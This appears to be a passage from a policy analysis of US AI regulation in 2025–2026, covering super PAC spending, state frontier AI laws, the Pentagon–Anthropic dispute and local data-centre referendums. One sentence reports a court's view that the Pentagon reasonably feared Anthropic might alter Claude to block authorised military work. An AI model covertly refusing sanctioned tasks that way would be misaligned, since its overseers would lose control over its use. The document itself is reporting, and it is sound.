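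Divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, makes agreement harder still. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the members elected in November to want strict AI rules and the president to prefer light ones, and hopes they will settle for a modest law. But divided government can't explain weak restraint in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Republican leaders decided which bills came to a vote, and the Senate's 60-vote rule does not explain why they showed so little interest in frontier safety.

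State governments face fewer hurdles. Most state legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority, and in California, New York and Illinois the same party held the legislature and the governorship. All three passed frontier AI laws, as the institutional explanation predicts. It does not explain why those laws were so mild, or why Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that his own party had passed.

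### Who could supervise a frontier developer

An agency that licenses AI models needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Without them, it must either approve whatever companies submit or delay models without a good reason. Officials who know this may reasonably hesitate to require licenses.

Federal expertise in AI appears to be scarce and concentrated in one agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, as the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to red-team the best models, or attack them to find their weaknesses. That claim may be too strong, since CAISI has published tests of leading Chinese models. But CAISI examines American models through voluntary agreements, which a company can end if they become inconvenient.

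Agencies' lack of staff is partly a result of weak restraint as well as a cause of it. Congress decides what agencies can spend, and it would have more reason to pay for AI specialists if a law gave them something to enforce. Some rules also need few officials. Illinois will make developers hire independent auditors, and enforcing a disclosure law mostly means checking whether a company has published its plan. Weak agencies can help explain why there is no licensing system, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of federal audits.

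### A strong state with other priorities

Another view is that the American state is strong and has used its strength for purposes other than safety. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Three months earlier, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on its AI.

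Anthropic's military contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated its technology a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to a chronology drawn from court documents in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

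Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called a parallel designation under a different rule "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

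The designation showed that the government would confront a leading developer over something it cared about, although it was not state restraint as defined here, because Anthropic could still develop and release its models. A government afraid of upsetting AI investors would have had reason to avoid the dispute. The dispute is easier to reconcile with the money explanation, since Anthropic funds the opponents of the industry's largest super PAC, but it began over contract terms.

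In early December the government reportedly intervened in research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*, any further research was to stay with a small team working closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

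The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that such testing gives defenders time to act. They did not announce a pause, but they restricted access to the research and now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA had since disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI.

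A request is not binding, but a company that remembers the June order might not feel free to refuse one. VandeHei describes something "like a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is accurate, federal restraint is stronger than the public record of laws suggests. Officials would also have a reason not to want a statute, because private requests let them choose their targets, while a law would apply to every developer and let courts and voters see how officials used it.

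### Telling belief from interest

Donors give money to politicians who already agree with them. Politicians also tend to find their backers' arguments convincing. Either way, politicians with industry support oppose regulation more often than others, so this pattern alone can't show whether money changed anyone's mind.

Sacks illustrates the difficulty. He and his venture capital firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he shaped federal policy, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, called the waivers that allowed this a "sham". Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, said he objected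 more to Sacks's judgment than to his conflicts of interest.

Influence can also run from officials to companies. In June 2025 Sacks told technology executives that they were losing the public argument and needed "to get organized and speak out on behalf of industry", CIO Dive reported. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC, began two months later. The speech probably didn't create the super PAC, but Sacks wanted the industry to fight without anyone having to pay him to want that.

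Positions taken before the AI super PACs were created in 2025 are better evidence of conviction. Cruz held a hearing on AI in 2016 and opposed licensing in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was urging Congress to regulate in 2023, so Cruz did not get his view from OpenAI. By 2025 Altman had moved towards Cruz's position, as the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* recounts. Cruz could still have been responding to other businesses, since technology investors and companies were giving to politicians long before 2025.

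Another useful test is whether a politician's stated principles conflict with a backer's interests. Cruz wants to ban children under 13 from social media and to stop platforms from using algorithms to promote content to those under 17, which would make companies such as Meta lose young users. His willingness to regulate there fits his claim that he acts on visible harm. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, argued in an opinion piece published by his office that slowing innovation would let China write the rules. That shows the belief crosses party lines, but Liccardo represents part of Silicon Valley, so conviction and local interest would both favor his position.

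Researchers could also track legislators who supported audits before the super PACs appeared. If 30% of those whom the super PACs later helped or attacked dropped their support, compared with 20% of similar legislators whom they left alone, money might account for the ten-point difference. But a super PAC that defeats one legislator can frighten many others. If some of the 20% changed their position for that reason, the comparison would understate the effect of the money.

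Even proof that every official was sincere would not rule out the influence of money. Suppose two candidates sincerely disagree about regulating AI, and a super PAC's advertising helps the one who opposes regulation win. The money has changed who votes on the law without changing the winner's opinions.

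## Does industry money decide laws and elections?

A donation might change how a legislator votes, and an advertising campaign might change who wins an election. Either could also discourage someone from proposing a rule. Researchers have measured the effect on legislators' votes many times, but they have little to measure when a bill is never introduced.

### What research finds about money and votes

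In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics if it could buy policies worth so much more. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited the question with newer figures. Defence contractors and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. If such small donations could buy such large contracts, contractors should have given far more. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies did not even have a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives money directly to candidates.

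The three researchers then reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donors' side. The researchers also tested whether donations were related to the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member only with their own record in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

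Sugar may be an exception. In 1985 the House voted 267 to 146 to keep sugar subsidies. According to one estimate that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite, it would have voted 210 to 203 to end them if the industry had given no money. Few voters follow sugar policy, so the result fits Culpepper's theory that business does best on issues that get little public attention.

These findings are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because they concern recorded votes and direct donations. Congress has held very few recorded votes on AI. The law at the time limited each PAC's direct donations to $10,000 per candidate over two years, whereas Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, spent more than 800 times that amount against one candidate in 2026.

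Donors also choose whom to support, which makes ordinary data hard to interpret. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices, asking them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It told the other offices only that the members were constituents.

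Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. Those shares represent about eight offices and three offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting of some kind (about half of each group did), but they met more senior people. Only nine legislators later co-sponsored the bill, too few to show whether better access changes laws.

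Even if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists work by helping sympathetic legislators, access still matters, because a lobbyist needs a meeting with a legislator to offer help such as a draft amendment.

### Why threats leave so little evidence

Money can also have an effect if nobody spends it. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model an interest group that offers to support a candidate and threatens to support the opponent instead. Suppose it gives the favourite in a race $2,000 and would give the opponent $10,000 if the favourite opposed its policy. By refusing, the favourite would lose $2,000 and face an opponent with $10,000 more, a swing of $12,000. The group therefore gets the influence of a $12,000 donation for $2,000:

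influence = money given + money threatened

An outsider reading the filings sees only the $2,000. Kalla and Broockman say that research that counts only donations is like judging the role of guns in robberies by counting only the shots fired.

The model predicts that a group with a narrow policy aim will give mainly to candidates who are sure to win, while a group that cares which party governs will give mainly in close races. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in donations to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. Their model also implies that limits on donations weaken interest groups by capping how much they can threaten to spend as well as how much they can give, though super PACs face no such limit.

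A group can use the same pool of money to threaten many legislators at once, as long as most of them give way. With $10 million, it can frighten 50 legislators if each expects to be the one it attacks. If all 50 defy it, it has only $200,000 to spend against each. Its power therefore depends partly on what legislators think their colleagues will do, and a public failure can hurt it more than the loss of the money it spent.

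The best evidence on unlimited spending comes from the states. In 2010 the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision ended bans on independent election spending by companies in 23 states. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, compared each of these states with a weighted average of unaffected states that had followed a similar path before 2010. They estimate that the decision reduced top corporate tax rates by about 4% of their level and made the rules for lawsuits more favorable to companies. It had no clear effect on abortion or gun laws, in which companies have little stake. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the potential for company spending may influence policy more than the spending itself.

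But *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023) used the same court decision and ten years of data, and found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks or revenue, though its results don't rule out a moderate effect. Together, these studies make it unlikely that money routinely buys laws. More plausibly, money gets donors a hearing and shifts policy somewhat on subjects that companies care about and voters ignore.

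### The attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Several big technology companies and investors wanted it. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. At this stage the industry's side won, and the politics were quiet because the moratorium was an obscure clause in a very long bill.

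Once the moratorium drew attention, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to it. So did child-safety groups and musicians, who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and offered Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn accepted, then changed her mind and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

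That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the clause once they knew it would lose. Still, the defeat counts against the view that American institutions alone explain why so little passes, because budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break ties, so four Republican objectors were enough to defeat the clause.

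Olson's theory helps explain why the moratorium failed. A scattered public would have struggled to stop it, but attorneys general, governors and the music industry were already organised and each had a lot to lose. The AI industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium.

No AI super PAC existed at the time. By the autumn Leading the Future did, with a promised budget of over $100 million. Supporters of preemption tried again, but the prospect of election money was not enough to change the outcome. They hoped to use the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard in November, but in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill would not include one.

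Trump then acted alone with the order of 11 December 2025, which set up the task force against state AI laws. He threatened to withhold federal broadband funding, much as in Cruz's version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

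None of these steps was a statute, and Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that an agency has no more authority than the president to cancel state laws. But a state can give way before any court rules. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before a ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast reported that, according to EPIC, the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it.

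The White House also pressured individual legislators. In early 2026 it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Utah was not among the three states that had frontier AI laws by the end of the year. But Fiefia attacked super PAC money and "tech oligarch" influence in his campaign for the state Senate, and he won in June. A Republican legislator has good reason to fear a Republican president, so the fate of his bill is weak evidence about donors' influence.

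### Two state laws before and after the governors changed them

California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in late 2025, and both lost their strictest provisions on the way.

| | As introduced | In mid-2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | January: protection for whistleblowers and a public computing centre | July: also published safety plans, incident reports and yearly outside audits from 2030 | September: plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no audits; up to $1 million per violation |
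| RAISE Act | March: safety plans, outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | June, as passed by legislators: no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million | December, with agreed amendments: plans and incident reports within 72 hours, but no audits or limit on release; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

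Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 53 as a modest bill a few months after Governor Newsom vetoed his much stricter S.B. 1047. In July, after Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency, Wiener added duties for developers. The audit requirement was then removed before the final vote. Wiener seems to have been deterred from starting with a stricter bill, probably by the threat of another veto, since the AI super PACs did not exist yet.

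New York's legislature passed a strict bill, and Governor Hochul negotiated it down to a text close to California's law. Matching California gave her a respectable reason for the change, because developers would face similar rules in both states. She was also about to run for re-election, and she signed the act about a week after Trump had threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding. Leading the Future had already named Alex Bores, one of the act's two main sponsors, as its first target. Any of these pressures could have moved Hochul, and the public record doesn't show which ones did.

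These events fit the blocking power explanation fairly well. Opponents of strict rules lost when they needed a majority in Congress but did well when they needed only one governor. However, blocking a law is easier than passing one for everybody, including groups with no money. Showing that money made the difference would require evidence that a governor would have signed the strict version without it, and neither Newsom nor Hochul has given any sign of that. Newsom also vetoed S.B. 1047 before the super PACs arrived, and that veto did more to limit state regulation than anything that happened afterward, so election spending was not necessary to weaken a state law. Ordinary lobbying could still have helped in both states.

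### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First, the rival network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million for him, as Stan reported. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026.

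Published totals for the race differ because they cover different committees. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two main networks' spending at $21.3 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, including spending by other groups that favour regulation. One of those groups was You Can Push Back, an AI-focused super PAC funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen. It had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by the week before the vote, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Different filing dates probably explain much of the remaining gap.

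Leading the Future's target lost, but the winner, Lasher, supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies he blamed for the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

It is also doubtful that the attacks caused the defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and then came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin argues that a backlash against the attacks lifted Bores. But Calvin supported Bores, and $15 million of advertising for Bores must also have helped, so the backlash may have mattered less than Calvin claims.

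Unlike most of the industry's advertisements, one early attack ad against Bores discussed AI. Michigan Public reported that it claimed laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The ad thereby told voters who might never have heard of the act that Bores had written a law to regulate AI companies, something most Americans want.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, sees the spending as a signal to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future was warning them not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support anyone who did. This would explain why the industry network attacked Bores and left Lasher alone, although both had supported the same act. A legislator who took the warning seriously could still vote for an AI law but would be more reluctant to write one.

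For that legislator, the result was ambiguous. Bores lost, but almost twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him, and he came from far behind to finish second. If a threat attracts a larger sum from the other side, it may even help the target. But few legislators can count on such help, and Kovacevich himself thought a similar contest unlikely.

### The November results without the crypto money

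AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, including primaries, Stan reported, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of the money went to the race in New York's 12th District. The other 67 seats received an average of less than $1 million each.

Some news stories report a much larger sum. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combines AI and cryptocurrency money, and less than a third of the total came from AI groups. In the first 12 competitive races with a result, White found that $74.7 million was spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money came from crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million of it on the Ohio Senate election alone.

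With the crypto groups removed, AI money appears in nine of those races, and the sums are fairly small.

| Race | AI money, including primaries | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) and $612,000 against her | Democrat |
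| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Republican |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Democrat |

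The groups in this table had different aims. Public First's network supported Marques and Ricketts and opposed Evans. You Can Push Back funded the support for Rutinel. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, opposed Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary. The money in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas came from the Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group.

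The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Stan puts the spending by two super PACs linked to Leading the Future at $4.8 million, more than White's figure from the day before. Late filings may explain the difference, or the two counts may treat a new group, Building the Future, differently. That group, which supports data centres, had spent $400,000 on Graham by mid-October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998.

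Most of the general-election money went to races where it was unlikely to affect the result. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in competitive races.

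Sledge reads the change as a retreat and quotes campaign-finance observers who think the groups had discovered how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, but part of the change comes from the election calendar. The real contest in a safe district is the primary, so a group that had just fought a close primary there would move from "contested" to "safe" spending in the general election without changing its plans. Chamon and Kaplan would also expect such a group to prefer sure winners, whatever voters thought of AI.

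### Failure, deterrence or a Democratic wave

The network mostly avoided close races, so those races are a poor test of whether its money worked. People who say it failed can point to a long list of defeats, and Rogelberg had concluded by June that AI companies were "getting very little in return" from 35 elections. But if the network aimed to gain friends in the next Congress, it has them, mainly in safe seats. Those members may now answer its calls sooner, the kind of benefit Kalla and Broockman's experiment would suggest. Election results can't show whether they will also vote differently.

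The defeats seem to reflect a national swing toward Democrats more than the effect of AI money. Democrats won control of both chambers and all eight races in the table where they had a candidate. Republicans lost whether their support came from the safety side or the industry side, so party predicts the results much better than the source of the AI money does. The best test would compare these Republicans with others in similar seats who received no AI money. If both groups lost equally often, the money neither helped nor hurt.

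Even so, AI may have contributed to the swing. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that a candidate can turn an opponent's AI support into a weakness. But AI was far from most voters' main concern. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. A few million dollars of advertising on either side could easily have little effect in an election about other issues.

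Deterrence is the hardest possibility to dismiss, because tallies of wins and losses leave out shelved bills and candidates who never ran. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the presence or absence of super PAC money can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign.

Several events suggest, though, that the threat has not worked well. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three state laws 13 days after Bores lost. Governor Pritzker is a billionaire who can pay for his own campaigns, so he is harder to frighten than most, but the legislators who passed the bill did not have that protection. Fiefia and Lasher both openly defied AI money and won. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte put their names to a frontier AI bill.

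The method's original success also looks less convincing now. Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after the crypto super PAC Fairshake opposed him, but he won the state's other seat in 2026 despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent on the race. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence depended on legislators' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. The AI groups were not involved in Ohio, but legislators judging those groups' threats will have noticed the result.

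The evidence supports only a limited version of the claim that industry money decides laws and elections. Industry influence may have helped soften state laws and keep strict proposals off the federal agenda. But the industry could not get federal preemption of state AI laws through a Republican Congress, even with the president's support, and its money did not decide competitive elections. The threat of industry spending probably deterred some legislators, but not enough to stop new bills on frontier AI.

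Some donors seem to have reached a harsher verdict. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). He called the matter "so much of a distraction". The super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

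Altman had reasons to distance himself from an unpopular campaign. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says the company itself has never given to a super PAC, though its president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. But the super PAC still had money to back up its threat. It finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

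## Does dependence on AI investment survive voter opposition and falling share prices?

If governments avoid restraining AI developers because they need the investment, we would expect them to protect data-centre construction above all. A ban on building stops the investment itself, while an audit costs a developer almost nothing. But in 2026 many American towns and several governors blocked or paused construction and few of them asked about the safety of the models, which is nearly the opposite of what this theory predicts.

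### Who gains and who pays

The main gains from AI investment are growth in national GDP and higher share prices, which do little for households that own no shares. The drawbacks are mostly local. A large data centre takes up land, uses water for cooling and can draw as much electricity as a city, and its neighbours may face noise and fumes from gas generators. The power company may also charge all its customers for new lines and plants. The town gets few permanent jobs in return.

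Mancur Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why people organise against data centres more readily than against unsafe models. The risk from a dangerous model is spread over the whole population, so hardly anyone has enough at stake to campaign. The burdens of a data centre fall on a few thousand neighbours, who can easily meet and need few allies. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a referendum on up to $50 billion in bonds for data-centre equipment (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

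### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the election tracker Ballotpedia. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. The table groups the results using the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
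| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, later public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new land use or the terms of a project | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) also reports that the restrictive side won 40 of 41 measures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports 46 wins out of 47 measures on the same day. At least part of the difference comes from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and pauses and Ballotpedia counts three. Ballotpedia also gives a total of 47 measures, but for the whole year up to 13 November.

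Ohio held 21 of the votes. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a grassroots group called Conserve Ohio supported amendments to the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, some with more than 70% of the vote. A charter is a city's basic law, and the council can't change it without another public vote. Many of the year's bans across the country apply to sites that can draw 25 megawatts or more, and Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, could draw up to 1,400. Residents there voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the data centre (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

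In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, a similar majority rejected the village's terms with EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, is weak evidence of support for data centres. The town voted 325 to 105 against a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on several kinds of large development. The proposal would not have affected the data centre that the town had already approved, and the mayor disputes that the vote was a referendum on data centres (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The industry won more clearly on 1 December, when Clarksville approved its bonds (Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing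 for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). However, that project was already under construction, and the two measures concerned its financing rather than whether to build it.

The restrictive side's 40 wins in 41 local votes overstate the opposition somewhat, because places where residents were content had little reason to hold a vote. Of the 38 measures on the ballot by September, 31 came from citizens' petitions. But polls of people who did not choose the subject also found opposition. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Democrats' good year can't explain the local results, because the restrictive side won 88% of the vote across Morgan County, Illinois, which would be very hard without voters from both parties.

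### Power bills in Georgia and permits in Texas

Georgia's Public Service Commission sets the rates of Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company. Under Republican control, it approved six increases in three years, which together added $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025. In November 2026 they kept one of those seats and won a third, giving them their first majority in at least 20 years. Pro-industry groups had spent more than $3 million supporting the Republican who lost the open seat.

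Much of the rise in Georgia's bills paid for fuel and two new nuclear reactors, so voters may have blamed data centres for costs the centres did not cause. Georgia Power argues that data centres will lower bills. According to Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, the company said a planned OpenAI site in Savannah would save a typical customer $15 a month, but would not explain the details. Even if that estimate is right, the saving would offset only about a third of the earlier increases.

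Texas is a harder test of economic dependence because about a quarter of planned American AI construction is there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015, and in late 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026, as rural communities objected to new projects, he wanted to abolish the tax break. In August he paused approvals to power up large new sites, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects.

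Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office cleared the way for data center permits to resume, although the state's grid operator had not published the review that was supposed to come first (Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa had predicted for months that he would lift the pause after the election. Abbott's reversals suggest that an approaching election can outweigh a governor's interest in investment, but perhaps only while the governor needs votes.

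Hinojosa promised a moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Since winning she has reassured business, telling CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers." She takes office on 19 January, and most laws passed in the spring would not take effect until September 2027. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also favour a pause, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) says Ohio's does too. A pause in Maine would reverse the policy of Governor Janet Mills, who vetoed a state moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

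States are also reconsidering the tax breaks that Charles Lindblom would have called inducements. Texas's exemption could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion, and 23 state senators support repeal, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Governments that believed they had to keep offering these tax breaks would be unlikely to withdraw them during a boom.

### New York's opposite choices

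New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. In June 2026 the legislature passed a one-year pause by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for up to a year for sites of 50 megawatts or more. Requests to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts to the state's grid were pending, according to the law firm Linklaters. The order halted $10 billion of development (Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026)).

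Seven months earlier, the same governor had removed the audits and the limit on release from New York's frontier AI law. Economic dependence predicts that a governor worried about investment would do the reverse, accepting the audits and refusing the moratorium. Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics fits the contrast much better, because voters were watching power bills and building sites, while very few were following how a bill on AI models defined unreasonable risk.

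A defender of the dependence theory could answer that New York had less to lose because it has fewer data centres than Texas or Virginia. Hochul may also have thought that strict rules on models would drive away developers' offices and well-paid staff, while a data centre brings few permanent jobs. But Texas depends on construction far more than New York does, and its governor paused permits too.

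### What voters objected to

Voters mostly gave reasons that had little to do with frontier models. Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election" and that data centres were the visible part of the problem. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, found that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Mansoor that people were also worried about health and the environment, and angry at the power of technology companies.

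The restrictive side averaged 76% of the vote when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it did not. This suggests that voters objected to data centres in particular more than to large industrial projects in general.

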